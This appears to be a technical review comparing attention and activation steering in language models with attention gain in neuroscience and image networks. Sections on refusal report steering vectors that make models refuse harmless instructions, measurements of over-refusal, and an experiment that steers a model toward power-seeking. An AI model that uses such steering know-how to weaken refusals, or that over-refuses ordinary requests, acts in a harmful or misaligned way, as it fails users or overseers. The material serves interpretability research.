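If V and W are equal, a bias of any size leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, attention in monkeys had its largest effects when two different stimuli shared a receptive field. In a simulation by Lee and Maunsell, switching attention between a preferred and a null stimulus changed the response about six times as much as moving attention onto a single preferred stimulus. A boosted instruction should therefore matter most when something else in the prompt favours a different answer, whereas an added vector should push equally hard with or without that conflict.

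In *Gain, not concomitant changes in spatial receptive field properties, improves task performance*, Fox, Birman and colleagues (2023) ran a close equivalent in CORnet-Z, an image network whose four layers imitate visual areas from V1 to inferior temporal cortex. The network received a grid of four pictures and had to detect whether one of them showed a given kind of object, such as a ferris wheel. When the researchers multiplied the input around the cued picture by up to four, performance rose from 0.71 to 0.80 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

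When the final classifier read only the units that covered the cued picture, performance improved without the gain, and adding the gain brought no further improvement. The gain had helped by reducing the influence of the three irrelevant pictures.

The gain also shifted and shrank the units' receptive fields, and some neuroscientists had proposed that these changes were the real source of attention's benefits. To test this, the researchers rewired the network to reproduce the changes without the gain, and performance stayed between 0.69 and 0.71. Performance was 0.78 with a flat gain over the cued quarter of the grid, which caused no gain-dependent change in receptive fields.

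Language models offer only indirect evidence. Steering attention worked very well when a prompt contained both an outdated fact and its replacement, and did nothing for trivia questions where the instruction contained no facts, but those tasks differ in many other ways. The logic puzzles of Guardieiro and colleagues give more direct evidence, since boosting attention mattered mainly when hostile text competed with the rules. But the model already solved nearly all the puzzles that had no hostile text, so boosting could not have helped much on those.

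A proper test would apply both kinds of steering to the same instruction and request, with and without a sentence that contradicts the instruction. It should measure the change in the log-odds of the answer instead of the success rate. Without the contradiction, the model may succeed nearly every time, and neither method could then raise the rate.

### Saturation

A bias multiplies the odds of attending to the favoured tokens:

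p′ / (1 − p′) = e^B × p / (1 − p).

This is the contrast gain of the cortical model. In the formula for a neuron's response, a c / (a c + s), the constant s plays the same role as the total weight of the unfavoured tokens here. If an instruction starts with 5 percent of the attention, raising the gain from 100 to 1,000 increases its share only from 84 to 98 percent. By contrast, a value vector's effect on the output keeps growing in proportion to its strength.

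The contrast is less clear in behaviour, because a refusal rate cannot exceed 100 percent whichever method raises it. The dose-response curves in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* level off even though the intervention is an added vector. Directions for safety and content-policy refusals levelled off at lower strengths than directions for refusing requests that were underspecified or beyond the model's abilities. The model also rescales the residual stream after the vector is added, so once the vector dominates the state, doubling it mostly adds length that the rescaling removes.

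Scoring can distort these curves too. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) compared a keyword-based refusal scorer with an independent judge on 160 answers. The two agreed on 78 percent overall, but on only 60 percent at steering strength 10 and 50 percent at strength 20. At those strengths, many answers had collapsed into repetition, which contains no refusal phrases, so the keyword scorer counted them as non-refusals. A refusal curve based on these scores could start to fall at high strength even though the model had not started to comply.

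A detail in Reynolds and Heeger suggests a better test. Neurons level off at high contrast even for stimuli they don't prefer, at firing rates well below their maximum, so the denominator must be causing the plateau. By the same reasoning, more bias should stop helping a weak instruction and a strong one at about the same share of attention, even if the model still follows the weak one only half the time. No study seems to have plotted the benefit of attention steering against the share of attention the instruction had before steering.

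### Sensitivity and criterion

In the third test, a refusal counts as a "yes" and a harmful request is the target, so refusing a harmful request is a hit and refusing a harmless one is a false alarm. A fixed vector that adds the same evidence for refusal to every request should lower only the criterion.

Reweighting could do better by drawing on the tokens that distinguish the requests. Suppose a head's evidence is

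p x + (1 − p) y,

where x comes from the revealing words and y from everything else. Let harmful and harmless requests differ by 2 in their average x and not at all in y, and let x and y each vary independently with standard deviation 1. Then

d′ = 2p / √(p² + (1 − p)²).

Increasing p, the revealing words' share, from 0.2 to 0.8 raises sensitivity from 0.49 to 1.94. Adding a constant to the evidence instead leaves sensitivity at 0.49.

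The refusal rates in the next table are invented, to show how the two outcomes would look in an experiment.

| Invented case | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 69% | 7% | 1.97 | 0.49 |
| Fixed vector | 84% | 16% | 1.99 | 0.00 |
| Reweighting | 84% | 2% | 3.05 | 0.53 |

Both interventions raise refusals of harmful requests to 84 percent, but they differ in how often the model refuses harmless ones. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, accuracy rises from 81 percent to 84 percent with the vector and 91 percent with reweighting. Accuracy can therefore improve even when the model is no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

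The prediction depends on which tokens receive the extra attention. In most language models each token can draw only on earlier ones, so an instruction at the start of the prompt has the same keys and values whatever request follows it. Increasing attention to that instruction adds similar content in every case, much as a fixed vector would, although the request can affect which words of the instruction a head attends to. Boosting attention to "refuse harmful requests" may therefore mainly shift the criterion, while boosting attention to the revealing words in the request could raise sensitivity. This inference fits the SpotLight result, where emphasizing an instruction to decline harmful requests also led to more refusals of harmless ones.

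### Sensitivity in image networks

Lindsay and Miller (2018), in *How biological attention mechanisms improve task performance*, measured both quantities in VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers. They replaced its final layer with classifiers that each detected one of 20 kinds of object. The unaided classifiers were right 64.4 percent of the time on test images made of two overlaid pictures and 55.6 percent of the time on grids of four pictures, compared with 50 percent by chance.

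Attention raised or lowered each unit's gain according to how strongly the unit preferred the target object. Applying attention at the last convolutional layer raised accuracy by 18.8 points on the overlaid pictures and 22.8 on the grids. It also gave a better trade-off between hits and false alarms than moving the classifier's threshold, which is equivalent to adding a constant to the classifier's final score.

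In another task, the network had to detect a striped pattern of a given orientation in a given quarter of the image. Attending to the orientation mainly lowered the criterion, because it shifted the network's response to everything toward the target. Attending to the location raised sensitivity more than attending to the orientation did. A score bias on chosen tokens resembles attention to a location because it selects by position, while a vector added to queries resembles attention to a feature because it selects by what the keys encode. If the parallel holds, a query vector that favours harm-related tokens would mostly lower the criterion, even though it steers attention.

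In *The Costs and Benefits of Goal-Directed Attention in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Roads and Love (2020) varied the intensity of attention. They inserted 512 non-negative trainable gains into the middle of VGG-16 and left the rest of the network fixed. They trained a separate set of gains for each of 200 target objects at each of five intensities. The lowest intensity gave the target no special weight in training, and the highest gave weight only to the target.

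As attention intensity increased, hits and false alarms both rose and the criterion kept falling, but sensitivity rose and then fell. On ordinary and overlaid photographs, sensitivity peaked when the target counted as much as all other objects together. On photographs chosen because they fool image networks, it peaked at the second-highest intensity. Hit rates alone would not have shown this decline, so an experiment on language models should try several values of B and record both hit and false-alarm rates at each.

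At the balanced intensity, the 512 gains also produced higher sensitivity than retraining the 4,096,000 weights in the network's last layer. Luo and colleagues suggest that the last layer comes too late to change how the network represents an image.

None of these networks used a softmax over tokens. They multiplied features or regions of an image, so their results show that gain can improve discrimination, but not that reweighting tokens will. The gains in VGG-16 are closer to the content methods that scale individual entries of activation vectors.

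### Signal detection studies of language models

Signal detection theory assumes that a change in response bias moves the criterion but does not affect sensitivity. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested this by telling models that either 20 or 80 percent of the texts they would judge came from an AI. The assumption held approximately. The higher figure moved the criterion in favor of answering "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at both figures, so no shift could be detected. A steering experiment therefore needs a task on which the unsteered model gives both answers reasonably often.

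Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of steering in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They took five models with 8 to 27 billion parameters and built a vector from each model's yes and no answers about whether using a tool made sense, for example running a humidifier in a very dry room. They then added the vector to that model's residual stream while it decided whether to call a software tool. The test had 600 cases, half of which warranted a call.

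The criterion moved toward acting in all five models. It moved most in Mistral Small 24B, from 0.39 to −0.13, and that model's share of calls rose from 37 to 55 percent. Accuracy changed by less than four points in every model. In Qwen3.5 27B, the shift was no larger than the shift produced by random vectors of the same length, and in Phi-4 it did not replicate on separate examples.

These results fit the prediction, but sensitivity stayed stable partly because the researchers chose steering strengths that kept it within 25 percent of its original value, among other criteria. Other results from the same study are more informative. On benchmarks with a fixed answer word, adding a single constant to that word's score worked as well as steering in 19 of 20 combinations of model and benchmark. Always steering toward action lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of 25 combinations, as one would expect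 if it helps models that act too rarely and hurts those that already act too often. Training on correct answers did raise sensitivity on the tool questions, so the method can detect such a change.

A fixed vector can also reduce sensitivity. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steered a vision-language model toward fear while it judged hazards in images. The criterion fell from 1.35 to −0.16, and sensitivity fell from 1.52 to 1.03. A random vector of the same size lowered sensitivity by a similar amount (0.60) but moved the criterion much less. The fear direction therefore explains most of the change in readiness to report danger, while the loss of sensitivity looks like general damage from a large disturbance. Because sensitivity can fall, the prediction for content steering should be only that a fixed vector won't raise it.

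There seems to be no comparable study of attention steering. The nearest evidence concerns ordinary prompts and comes from *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026). Gupta and Tanwisuth gave 13 models eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity, and measured refusals of the same safe and unsafe requests. The ten open-weight models received 850 requests per prompt, but the three proprietary models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30.

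The average criterion was 0.30 when prompts told the model to refuse unsafe requests and 0.55 when they told it to answer directly. It was lower with the refusal prompts in all 13 models. At a sensitivity of 2.4, which is typical of these results, the lower criterion corresponds to refusing 82 percent of unsafe requests instead of 74 percent, and 7 percent of safe requests instead of 4 percent. Effects on sensitivity were smaller and less consistent. Clearer prompts made models more likely to refuse but did not reliably improve their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones.

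If writing a safety instruction mainly moves the criterion, then making the model attend more to that instruction will probably do so too. However, Gupta and Tanwisuth counted every response other than a refusal as a "no", including clarifying questions and safe partial help. If a prompt led a model to offer a safe alternative to a dangerous request, they would have counted that response as a missed refusal.

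Older refusal experiments are hard to convert into these terms because computing sensitivity requires the same definition of refusal for harmless and harmful prompts. Cheng and colleagues, for example, looked for refusal phrases in responses to harmless prompts but scored responses to harmful ones with LlamaGuard 2, a safety classifier.

### Freezing the attention weights

A fourth test is to record a model's attention weights without steering, then steer it while forcing every head to use the recorded weights. Most of the steering vector's effect should survive if it acts through the content it adds, but the effect should disappear if it acts by redirecting attention. Cheng and colleagues have run this test on vectors that control refusal.

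The basic version of this test is trivial for attention steering, because restoring the original attention weights undoes the intervention. A more informative version, which no one seems to have tried, would keep the steering in place and freeze only the attention weights of later heads. If the effect survived, the steered heads must have passed it on as changed content. If it vanished, they must have worked by changing where later heads attend.

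The recorded attention weights also have to match the text. Once the steered model writes a different word from the unsteered model, the original run contains no weights for the text that follows. The experimenter has to pass the steered text through the unsteered model at each step and record the weights again, or measure only the first word of the answer.

Fox and colleagues ran a similar test on gain in their image network. They measured how much of the gain applied at the input reached the last layer, then divided it out there. Performance fell from 0.80 to 0.72, close to the original 0.71. Applying the same gain only at the last layer gave 0.79. The benefit therefore depended on the gain that reached the classifier, not on other changes along the way.

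### Tokens and neurons

The equations match in form, but the softmax normalizes over tokens, while the cortex normalizes over neurons. Lee and Maunsell's model is closer to an attention head because its weights apply to stimuli, but its normalization signals still come from pools of neurons.

Transformers also normalize across the entries of each vector when they rescale the residual stream, which looks more like division by a pool of neurons. Yang and Wang caution that such machine learning methods usually subtract the pool's average and compute its standard deviation, a step that may not be biologically plausible. An added steering vector appears in both the numerator and the denominator of this normalization, so normalization affects content steering too.

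The percentage gains measured in monkeys are also no guide to how large B should be. CORnet-Z, which lacks cortical-style normalization, needed a gain of four to match the benefit people get from a cue, far larger than the gains recorded in neurons. When Fox and colleagues raised every response to the power of 3.8 and then renormalized, a gain of 1.1 grew to 1.37 after one layer. A softmax exponentiates its scores before dividing, so a small addition to a score can likewise have a large effect on the weights.

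### The missing constant and attention sinks

In the cortical equation, the constant s lets attention strengthen the response to a lone stimulus. A standard softmax has no such constant, so if a head can read only one token, that token has a weight of 1 and no bias can change it. *Affine-Scaled Attention* notes that a head also can't lower the weights of all its tokens together, even when none of them is relevant.

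Many trained models have a partial substitute, the attention sink. This is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of attention in many heads although it has little to do with what the model is reading. Its value vector is often small, so attending to it adds little to the output. If its value is zero and the exponential of its score is E₀, the head's output becomes

Σⱼ Aⱼ Eⱼ vⱼ / (Σⱼ Aⱼ Eⱼ + E₀),

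where the sums leave out the sink. E₀ now stands where s stands in the cortical equation. Suppose the only other token has E = 1 and the sink has E₀ = 3. The token's weight is 0.25, and a gain of 4 raises it to 0.57. The convex hull that limits the head's output now has a corner at zero.

Lee and Maunsell do much the same thing. Their model always includes two stimuli, and when only one is on the screen, the absent one still contributes a baseline to the denominator. Without that baseline, attention could not affect the response to a single stimulus.

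The match is imperfect because an ordinary sink's score depends on the query, so E₀ changes from one position in the text to the next. The learned terms in models such as GPT-OSS are closer to a constant because training fixes them. Either kind of sink weakens the first prediction, because a bias can then strengthen even a lone source in the prompt by drawing attention away from the sink.

The effect of the gain also depends on whether the favoured tokens include the sink. In the example above, applying the gain of 4 to the sink as well leaves the other token at 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, unchanged. InstABoost places its instruction at the start of the prompt, where sinks tend to form, so anyone comparing two implementations should check whether each boosts the first token.

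### Later layers and the nature of cortical gain

Attention steering also changes content from the next layer on, because later heads compute their values partly from the reweighted head's output. Lindsay and Miller saw a related change in VGG-16. In the layer where they applied attention, units that preferred the attended orientation responded more strongly, and units that preferred other orientations responded more weakly. This pattern faded in later layers. Starting in the next layer, some units responded more strongly whenever the image matched the attended orientation, regardless of which orientation they preferred.

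The predictions about competition and saturation are therefore exact only for the steered head. InstABoost biases every layer, so most heads read values that earlier biases have already altered. Steering heads in a single layer would be a cleaner test.

Cortical gain also doesn't correspond neatly to either kind of steering. When attention raises a V4 neuron's response to a striped patch, later areas receive a stronger signal, so the content passed on has changed. The closest operation in a transformer is multiplying a value vector or an activation, which counts as content steering. But gain adds no information that wasn't in the stimulus, and when two stimuli compete, it favours one at the other's expense, as reweighting does. Luo, Roads and Love also point out that the input drives self-attention, while goal-directed attention in the brain comes from outside the visual system. The bias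 that an operator adds is therefore a better counterpart to the goal than the head's own scores, which are part of its response to the input.

Noise is another difference. *Attention in Psychology, Neuroscience, and Machine Learning* points out that many effects of attention in the brain, such as steadier firing and greater synchrony between neurons, make sense mainly as ways to strengthen the signal of noisy, spiking cells. Deep networks have no equivalent of this noise. This affects the third test, because amplifying a neuron's response improves sensitivity only if some of the noise enters after the amplification. A language model given the same text computes essentially the same scores each time. The only substantial randomness is in drawing the next word, and an experimenter can remove it by always taking the most likely word. The remaining noise is irrelevant variation between requests,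 so reweighting can raise sensitivity only by moving attention away from the tokens that carry this variation.

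## Whether steering content also moves attention

A content vector added to the residual stream also changes the queries and keys of later heads, so it can change where the model attends. The size of this effect depends on the vector, the keys in the text and which positions receive the vector.

### Expanding the score

Suppose someone adds a vector s to the residual stream at every position, and leave out layer normalization and position encoding for now. Each query then gains the same vector s_Q, which is s multiplied by the head's query matrix, and each key gains the same vector s_K. The score that position i gives to token j becomes

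(qᵢ + s_Q) · (kⱼ + s_K) / √d = (qᵢ · kⱼ + qᵢ · s_K + s_Q · kⱼ + s_Q · s_K) / √d.

The first term is the original score. The term qᵢ · s_K depends on the attending position but is the same for every token it attends to, and s_Q · s_K is the same everywhere, so the softmax cancels both. That leaves s_Q · kⱼ, the match between the steering vector and each token's key. Luo and colleagues prove that only this term can change the attention weights, so they change just as they do in query steering.

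Suppose a query is (1, 0) and tokens A and B have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1). Ignoring √d, the scores are 1 and 0, so A gets 73 percent of the attention. Adding s_Q = (0, 1) to the query and s_K = (2, 1) to both keys raises both scores to 4, so the tokens share the attention equally. The two cancelling terms add 3 to each score, and the match between s_Q and B's key adds 1 more to B's.

This result is exact only for the first attention layer after the addition. Later layers also receive what earlier layers computed from the steered state, which differs from position to position. Normalization makes the result less exact still. In Cheng and colleagues' algebra, which includes normalization, the vector is scaled by a different factor at each position, so the key-side terms vary between tokens and no longer cancel completely. Rotary position encoding also makes these terms vary.

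### Steering only some positions

The cancellation also happens only if every token receives the vector, and often only some do. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) lists four common choices for where to add it: every prompt token, the last prompt token, the output tokens, or all tokens.

If someone adds the vector during generation alone, the prompt tokens keep their original keys while the generated tokens gain s_K. A steered query then gives each generated token an extra score of

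b = (qᵢ + s_Q) · s_K / √d,

which no prompt token gets. This works like a score bias on the model's own output. In the example, let A be a prompt token and B a generated one. A's score is now 1 and B's is 4, so A's share of the attention falls from 73 to 5 percent. If s_K pointed the opposite way, A's share would rise to 95 percent. Part of b also grows with the square of the steering strength, because s_Q and s_K both grow with it.

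If steering adds the vector only to the prompt, later queries are unsteered at that layer. Their attention score for each prompt token then shifts by qᵢ · s_K / √d, with no term for the match between s_Q and the keys.

How strong the vector can be depends heavily on which token positions are steered. In the Cylindrical Representation experiments, the highest strength used was 3 for all tokens and 5 for all prompt tokens. For the last prompt token, or for output tokens only, it was 50 in a Gemma model and 80 in a Llama model. We can't tell from these limits how much of the difference comes from attention, because steering more tokens also adds more content.

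*One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) shows that a vector added to one token can imitate an extra word in the prompt. Suppose the last prompt token has a weight of 1 before normalization, and an added token would have a weight of 3. To give the head the same output without the added token, the vector must change both attention and content, raising the last token's weight to 4 and making its value one quarter its original value and three quarters the added token's. A single vector can do both if some direction changes the token's score without changing its value.

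The proof covers one layer and holds the rest of the context fixed. In experiments with four models on five tasks, Zhu and Zhu steered only a short span starting at the last prompt token, sometimes just that token. This often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering throughout and did less damage to general abilities. Attention may not be the reason, because the first steered words also become part of the text the model continues.

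*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) edits the stored keys and values of a past token once, after the model has processed the prompt. The stated advantage of a single edit is that it avoids the compounding effects that repeated steering can have across layers and generation steps.

### Focus tokens and lost attention

Steering often damages reasoning and retrieval. Luo and colleagues argue that when the steering vector is added to the queries, a main cause of this damage is that it reroutes attention. They chose to steer queries because doing so changes the attention scores through a single term.

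For each head at each generation step, they define the focus tokens as the smallest set that holds 80 percent of the attention without steering. All the others are tail tokens. In contexts averaging about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. The measure of lost attention is

ΔM = (focus tokens' total share with steering) − (their total share without it).

If steering reduces the focus tokens' share of attention from 80 to 65 percent, ΔM is −0.15. The researchers added a power-seeking vector to the queries of Llama 3.1 8B while it processed ordinary maths, instruction and reading prompts. At a strength of 4, the focus tokens' share fell by at least 10 percentage points in 31 percent of the combinations of head and step, and by at least 25 points in 10 percent.

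A shift in attention can show up in the model's answers. In one problem, a pizza delivery cost $15 and the task was to find the total with a tip of one fifth. The steered model replied that "the cost of the pizza is not provided". At strength 5, the model wrongly claimed that information was missing from 11 of 100 maths problems, compared with none when unsteered. Accuracy fell from 75 to 53 percent, so this kind of error explains at most half of the loss.

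### The SKOP projection

SKOP, short for Steering via Key-Orthogonal Projections, removes the part of a query vector that moves attention from focus tokens to tail tokens. It first runs the unsteered model on 4,000 calibration examples and records the focus tokens, the tail tokens and their keys. If a is a focus token and b a tail token, a steering vector r of strength λ changes the gap between their scores by

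λ r · (kₐ − k_b) / √d.

SKOP therefore looks for the directions in which focus keys differ most from tail keys. For each head it averages the products of these differences into a matrix,

Σ = average of (kₐ − k_b)(kₐ − k_b)ᵀ,

and the average squared change in the gap is then λ² rᵀ Σ r / d. The eigenvectors of Σ with the largest eigenvalues contribute most to this change. SKOP takes as many of them as account for 90 percent of the total, puts them in the columns of a matrix U, and subtracts the part of r that lies along them:

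r̃ = r − U Uᵀ r.

It does this only in the fifth of heads where rᵀ Σ r / |r|² is largest. The other heads get the original vector.

Suppose a head has two focus tokens with keys (3, 1) and (3, −1), and one tail token with key (0, 0). Subtracting the tail key from each focus key gives (3, 1) and (3, −1), so Σ is a diagonal matrix with entries 9 and 1. The first direction accounts for exactly 90 percent of the total. Let r be (−1, 0.5), and let λ/√d be 1. Steering with r lowers the focus tokens' scores by 2.5 and 3.5 and leaves the tail token's score unchanged. If each focus token started with 40 percent of the attention, their combined share falls from 80 to 18 percent.

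SKOP removes the first entry of r and leaves (0, 0.5). The focus tokens' scores change by +0.5 and −0.5, which gives them 60 and 22 percent of the attention. Their combined share hardly changes, but the head still mixes the two in different proportions.

### How much ability SKOP preserves

The comparison on Llama 3.1 8B used plain query steering, as Torop and colleagues proposed it. A language model graded power-seeking on a scale from 1 to 4. The other figures are percentages.

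| Test | Unsteered | Plain query steering | SKOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 75.2 | 22.5 | 66.6 |
| Science questions (ARC-Challenge) | 66.3 | 34.2 | 65.0 |
| Everyday reasoning (HellaSwag) | 70.5 | 38.3 | 65.2 |
| Instruction following (IFBench) | 26.2 | 11.5 | 25.0 |
| Truthful and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 46.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Power-seeking | 1.83 | 2.55 | 2.51 |

SKOP kept nearly all of the steering effect and most of the ability that plain steering removed. Gemma 2 9B showed a similar pattern on maths, scoring 79.0 percent unsteered, 20.4 percent with plain query steering and 66.4 percent with SKOP. The maths test had only 100 questions, so the gap between SKOP and the unsteered model is uncertain, but SKOP's lead over plain steering is far too large to be chance.

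The plain method looks worse here than it would if used carefully. The researchers chose the strength that steered most, regardless of the damage, and steered every head in every layer. They also added a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream at every layer, which cut maths accuracy to 14.0 percent, whereas Arditi and colleagues add theirs at only one layer.

The direction SKOP removes from the vectors matters more than the resulting loss of length. Shortening the vectors in the selected heads to the length they would have after projection, without removing that direction, gave 64.5 percent truthfulness and an average accuracy of 36.4 on maths and everyday reasoning. SKOP at the same strength gave 64.1 and 62.6.

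The choice of calibration text also matters. A quarter of the examples in the mixed calibration set came from GSM8K, which was also one of the tests. Calibrating only on reading-comprehension passages gave an average of 42.7 percent over the four ability tests, compared with 55.5 percent for the mixed set and 26.6 percent for plain steering, so much, but not all, of the benefit carries over to other kinds of task.

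### Longer contexts

Luo and colleagues also hid a fact in a long text and asked Llama 3.1 8B to retrieve it, while a steering vector pushed the model to put its whole answer in quotation marks. They built the vector from prompts with and without an instruction to use quotation marks this way.

| Context length (tokens) | 1,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval, unsteered | 100.0 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 97.8 |
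| Retrieval, plain query steering | 99.5 | 89.1 | 81.7 | 72.6 |
| Retrieval, SKOP | 99.8 | 95.0 | 92.1 | 88.2 |
| Quotation marks, plain query steering | 88.5 | 65.5 | 53.8 | 36.4 |
| Quotation marks, SKOP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 76.5 | 71.6 |

Retrieval probably declines because the hidden fact competes with more tokens in a longer text. Suppose its weight before normalization is 50,000 times that of each other token. It then gets 98 percent of the attention among 1,000 tokens and 76 percent among 16,000. If steering cuts that ratio to 10,000, the shares fall to 91 and 38 percent, so the same disturbance reduces attention to the fact much more in the longer text.

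Adding a vector to the attention input, which changes the values as well as the queries, preserved the formatting better than plain query steering at 16,000 tokens (65.8 percent) but gave worse retrieval (55.7 percent). The formatting result fits the algebra, since the value part adds the same content at any length. All these results come from one model and one formatting task.

### Why some rerouting has to remain

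A query acts only through the attention weights, so trying to prevent the damage by removing every part of the query vector that moves attention would remove the steering as well.

Luo and colleagues tried an approximate version, removing from r the directions in which a head's keys vary most. Removing directions that covered as little as 20 percent of that variation eliminated most of the gain in truthfulness, while the model's other abilities recovered. The approximate version could have left some useful steering intact, but it left little, which suggests that the vector's effect comes mainly from the directions that distinguish one token's key from another's.

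SKOP gets around this by letting attention move among the focus tokens and among the tail tokens. To test the split, Luo and colleagues steered only the selected fifth of heads, using either the part of the vector that SKOP keeps or the part it removes. The full vector raised truthfulness by 8.4 points and lowered ability by 29.1. The kept part raised truthfulness by 7.4 points and lowered ability by 6.0, while the removed part raised truthfulness by 1.7 and lowered ability by 18.4. They suspect that the useful effect comes from moving attention among the focus tokens, but they didn't measure that separately.

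None of this shows that rerouting attention matters as much when the vector is added to the residual stream. Query steering can only act by changing where the model attends, but a residual vector could produce the behaviour or the damage through the values and the MLPs without changing that. Luo and colleagues leave that case to future work.

### Attention shifts under residual steering

A few studies have measured attention while steering the residual stream, mostly in models that take images or sound as well as text. In these models it is easy to measure how much attention goes to the image or sound and how much to the text.

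In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) tested three 7-billion-parameter models on pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as a blue strawberry. They built a vector from the difference between asking "What color is this strawberry?" and "What color are most strawberries?", averaged over many objects, and added it at the last token in a few middle-to-late layers. On colour questions where the models had gone against the instruction, answering from memory when asked about the picture or the reverse, the vector could push the answer towards either the picture or memory.

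In LLaVA-Next, changing "most" to "this" in the prompt raised attention to the image by 13 percent, while the steering vector raised it to 40 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is an increase and the second is a level, but the researchers describe the vector's effect as much stronger. They steered only the last token, and earlier tokens can't attend to later ones, so the keys of the image tokens stayed the same. The shift toward the image therefore came mainly from the changed query, as the expansion predicts.

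A larger shift in attention did not mean more successful steering. LLaVA-Next moved its attention the most of the three models and Janus-Pro the least, but the vector turned 89.9 percent of LLaVA-Next's colour answers toward the picture, compared with 94.0 percent of Janus-Pro's. The researchers proposed that the vector works by shifting attention, but they did not test this by holding attention fixed.

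Whether a steering vector moves attention at all can depend on how it was built. In *Steering Where to Listen*, Lin and Lee (2026) compared two vectors in Qwen2-Audio, a model that answers questions about recordings. They built one by contrasting an instruction to focus on the meaningful part of the audio with an instruction to focus on all of it, and the other by contrasting the audio with silence. At the same nominal strength, the instruction vector clearly raised the share of attention on the audio, especially in later layers, while the silence vector hardly changed it. Writing the focus instruction into the prompt also hardly changed it.

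The instruction vector could also direct attention to a particular sound. Lin and Lee joined three clips into one recording and built a vector for one of the sounds, such as a cat. They then picked the stretch of audio where steering had raised attention most. It covered 61 percent of the correct clip on average, compared with 28 percent for a random guess and 32 percent when they asked the model directly for the time. In Audio Flamingo 3, it covered 69 percent. They gave the method the length of the clip, and they read the location from the attention weights rather than from the model's answers. The experiment therefore shows that steering can move attention precisely, but it doesn't show that the model uses the redirected attention.

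Other results suggest that steering content works mostly without moving attention. Cheng and colleagues added a refusal vector at every position in three text models and traced its effect through each model. Almost none of the most important connections led into queries or keys, and most of the vector's effect remained when they froze the attention weights.

Depth also matters, because a vector added near the end of the network can affect only the few attention heads that remain. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. A vector trained for the second-to-last layer worked no better than one added after that layer's attention step, where it could not change the layer's queries or keys.

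### Tracing attention scores to features

Attention maps show that a head's weights moved, but not what in the text attracted them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, break each score into parts that people can label. They use sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an internal state as a sum of a few features, such as one for first names. If the reading position contains features fₘ with strengths xₘ, and the token it reads contains features gₙ with strengths yₙ, the score is

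Σₘₙ xₘ yₙ (W_Q fₘ) · (W_K gₙ) / √d,

plus terms for biases and for whatever the autoencoder misses. Here W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key matrices. A steering vector simply adds one more entry to the list of features on each side. In principle, one could then compute which features in the text a vector will draw attention to before running the steered model.

The researchers tested such interactions in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from "yellow" to "banana" when the colour fits the fruit, and others do so when it doesn't. The researchers strengthened a feature for red and weakened one for yellow, only in the query-side input to these heads. The heads that respond to a match then attended less to "banana", those that respond to a mismatch attended more, and the model's answer changed to no. The features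 for red and yellow describe content, but here they acted by changing where the heads attended.

Other work finds these interactions in different ways. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) extracts query and key features without training an autoencoder. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) computes the score between every pair of features directly from a model's weights, but cautions that a high score does not mean a token gets the most attention. Kamath and colleagues note the same limit, and add that rotary encoding and normalization complicate the sum.

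They also found that heads can compensate for one another. To stop the model from completing a repeated name, they had to steer roughly 3 to 10 percent of its heads. When they froze the attention weights of the remaining heads, they had to steer fewer than half as many. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head starts to. A steering vector could therefore reroute attention in many heads and still have little effect on the answer.

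## Refusal

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but this often leads to over-refusal, where the model also refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

To refuse a harmful request without steering, a model has to recognize from the words that the request is harmful, then turn that recognition into a refusal. A steering vector is added partway through the network and can cause a refusal without the recognition step. A steering experiment can therefore show how the vector works without showing how the model recognizes harm.

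### Freezing attention during steering

In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues published the most direct evidence on how a steering vector produces refusal. They added a difference-of-means vector at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B, at every token of the prompt and the answer. With the vector added, the models refused 100, 97 and 98 of 100 harmless everyday instructions, respectively, almost all of which they answered without it.

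The researchers froze the attention weights to test whether the vector worked by moving attention. They recorded the weights for every word of the answer in a run without the vector, then forced the steered model to use them on the same text, so the vector could change anything except where the heads attended.

They also did the reverse, holding the values at their unsteered level and letting attention change. Two narrower tests removed only the vector's direct contribution, to the values in one test and to the input of the MLPs in the other. The table shows by how many percentage points each change reduced the steering effect on harmless instructions. The last column averages those three results with three from tests on harmful requests.

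| Change | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average of all six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights frozen | 3 | 11 | 5 | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57 | 96 | 47 | 64.00 |
| Direct contribution to values removed | 35 | 86 | 17 | 47.00 |
| Direct contribution to MLPs removed | 29 | 50 | 60 | 45.17 |

With frozen attention, the models still refused 97, 86 and 93 of the harmless instructions. With frozen values, they refused 43, 1 and 51.

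This fits the algebra of a single attention head, which picks up a vector added at every token no matter which tokens it attends to. Freezing attention might matter more with a vector added at only one token, but Cheng and colleagues did not test this.

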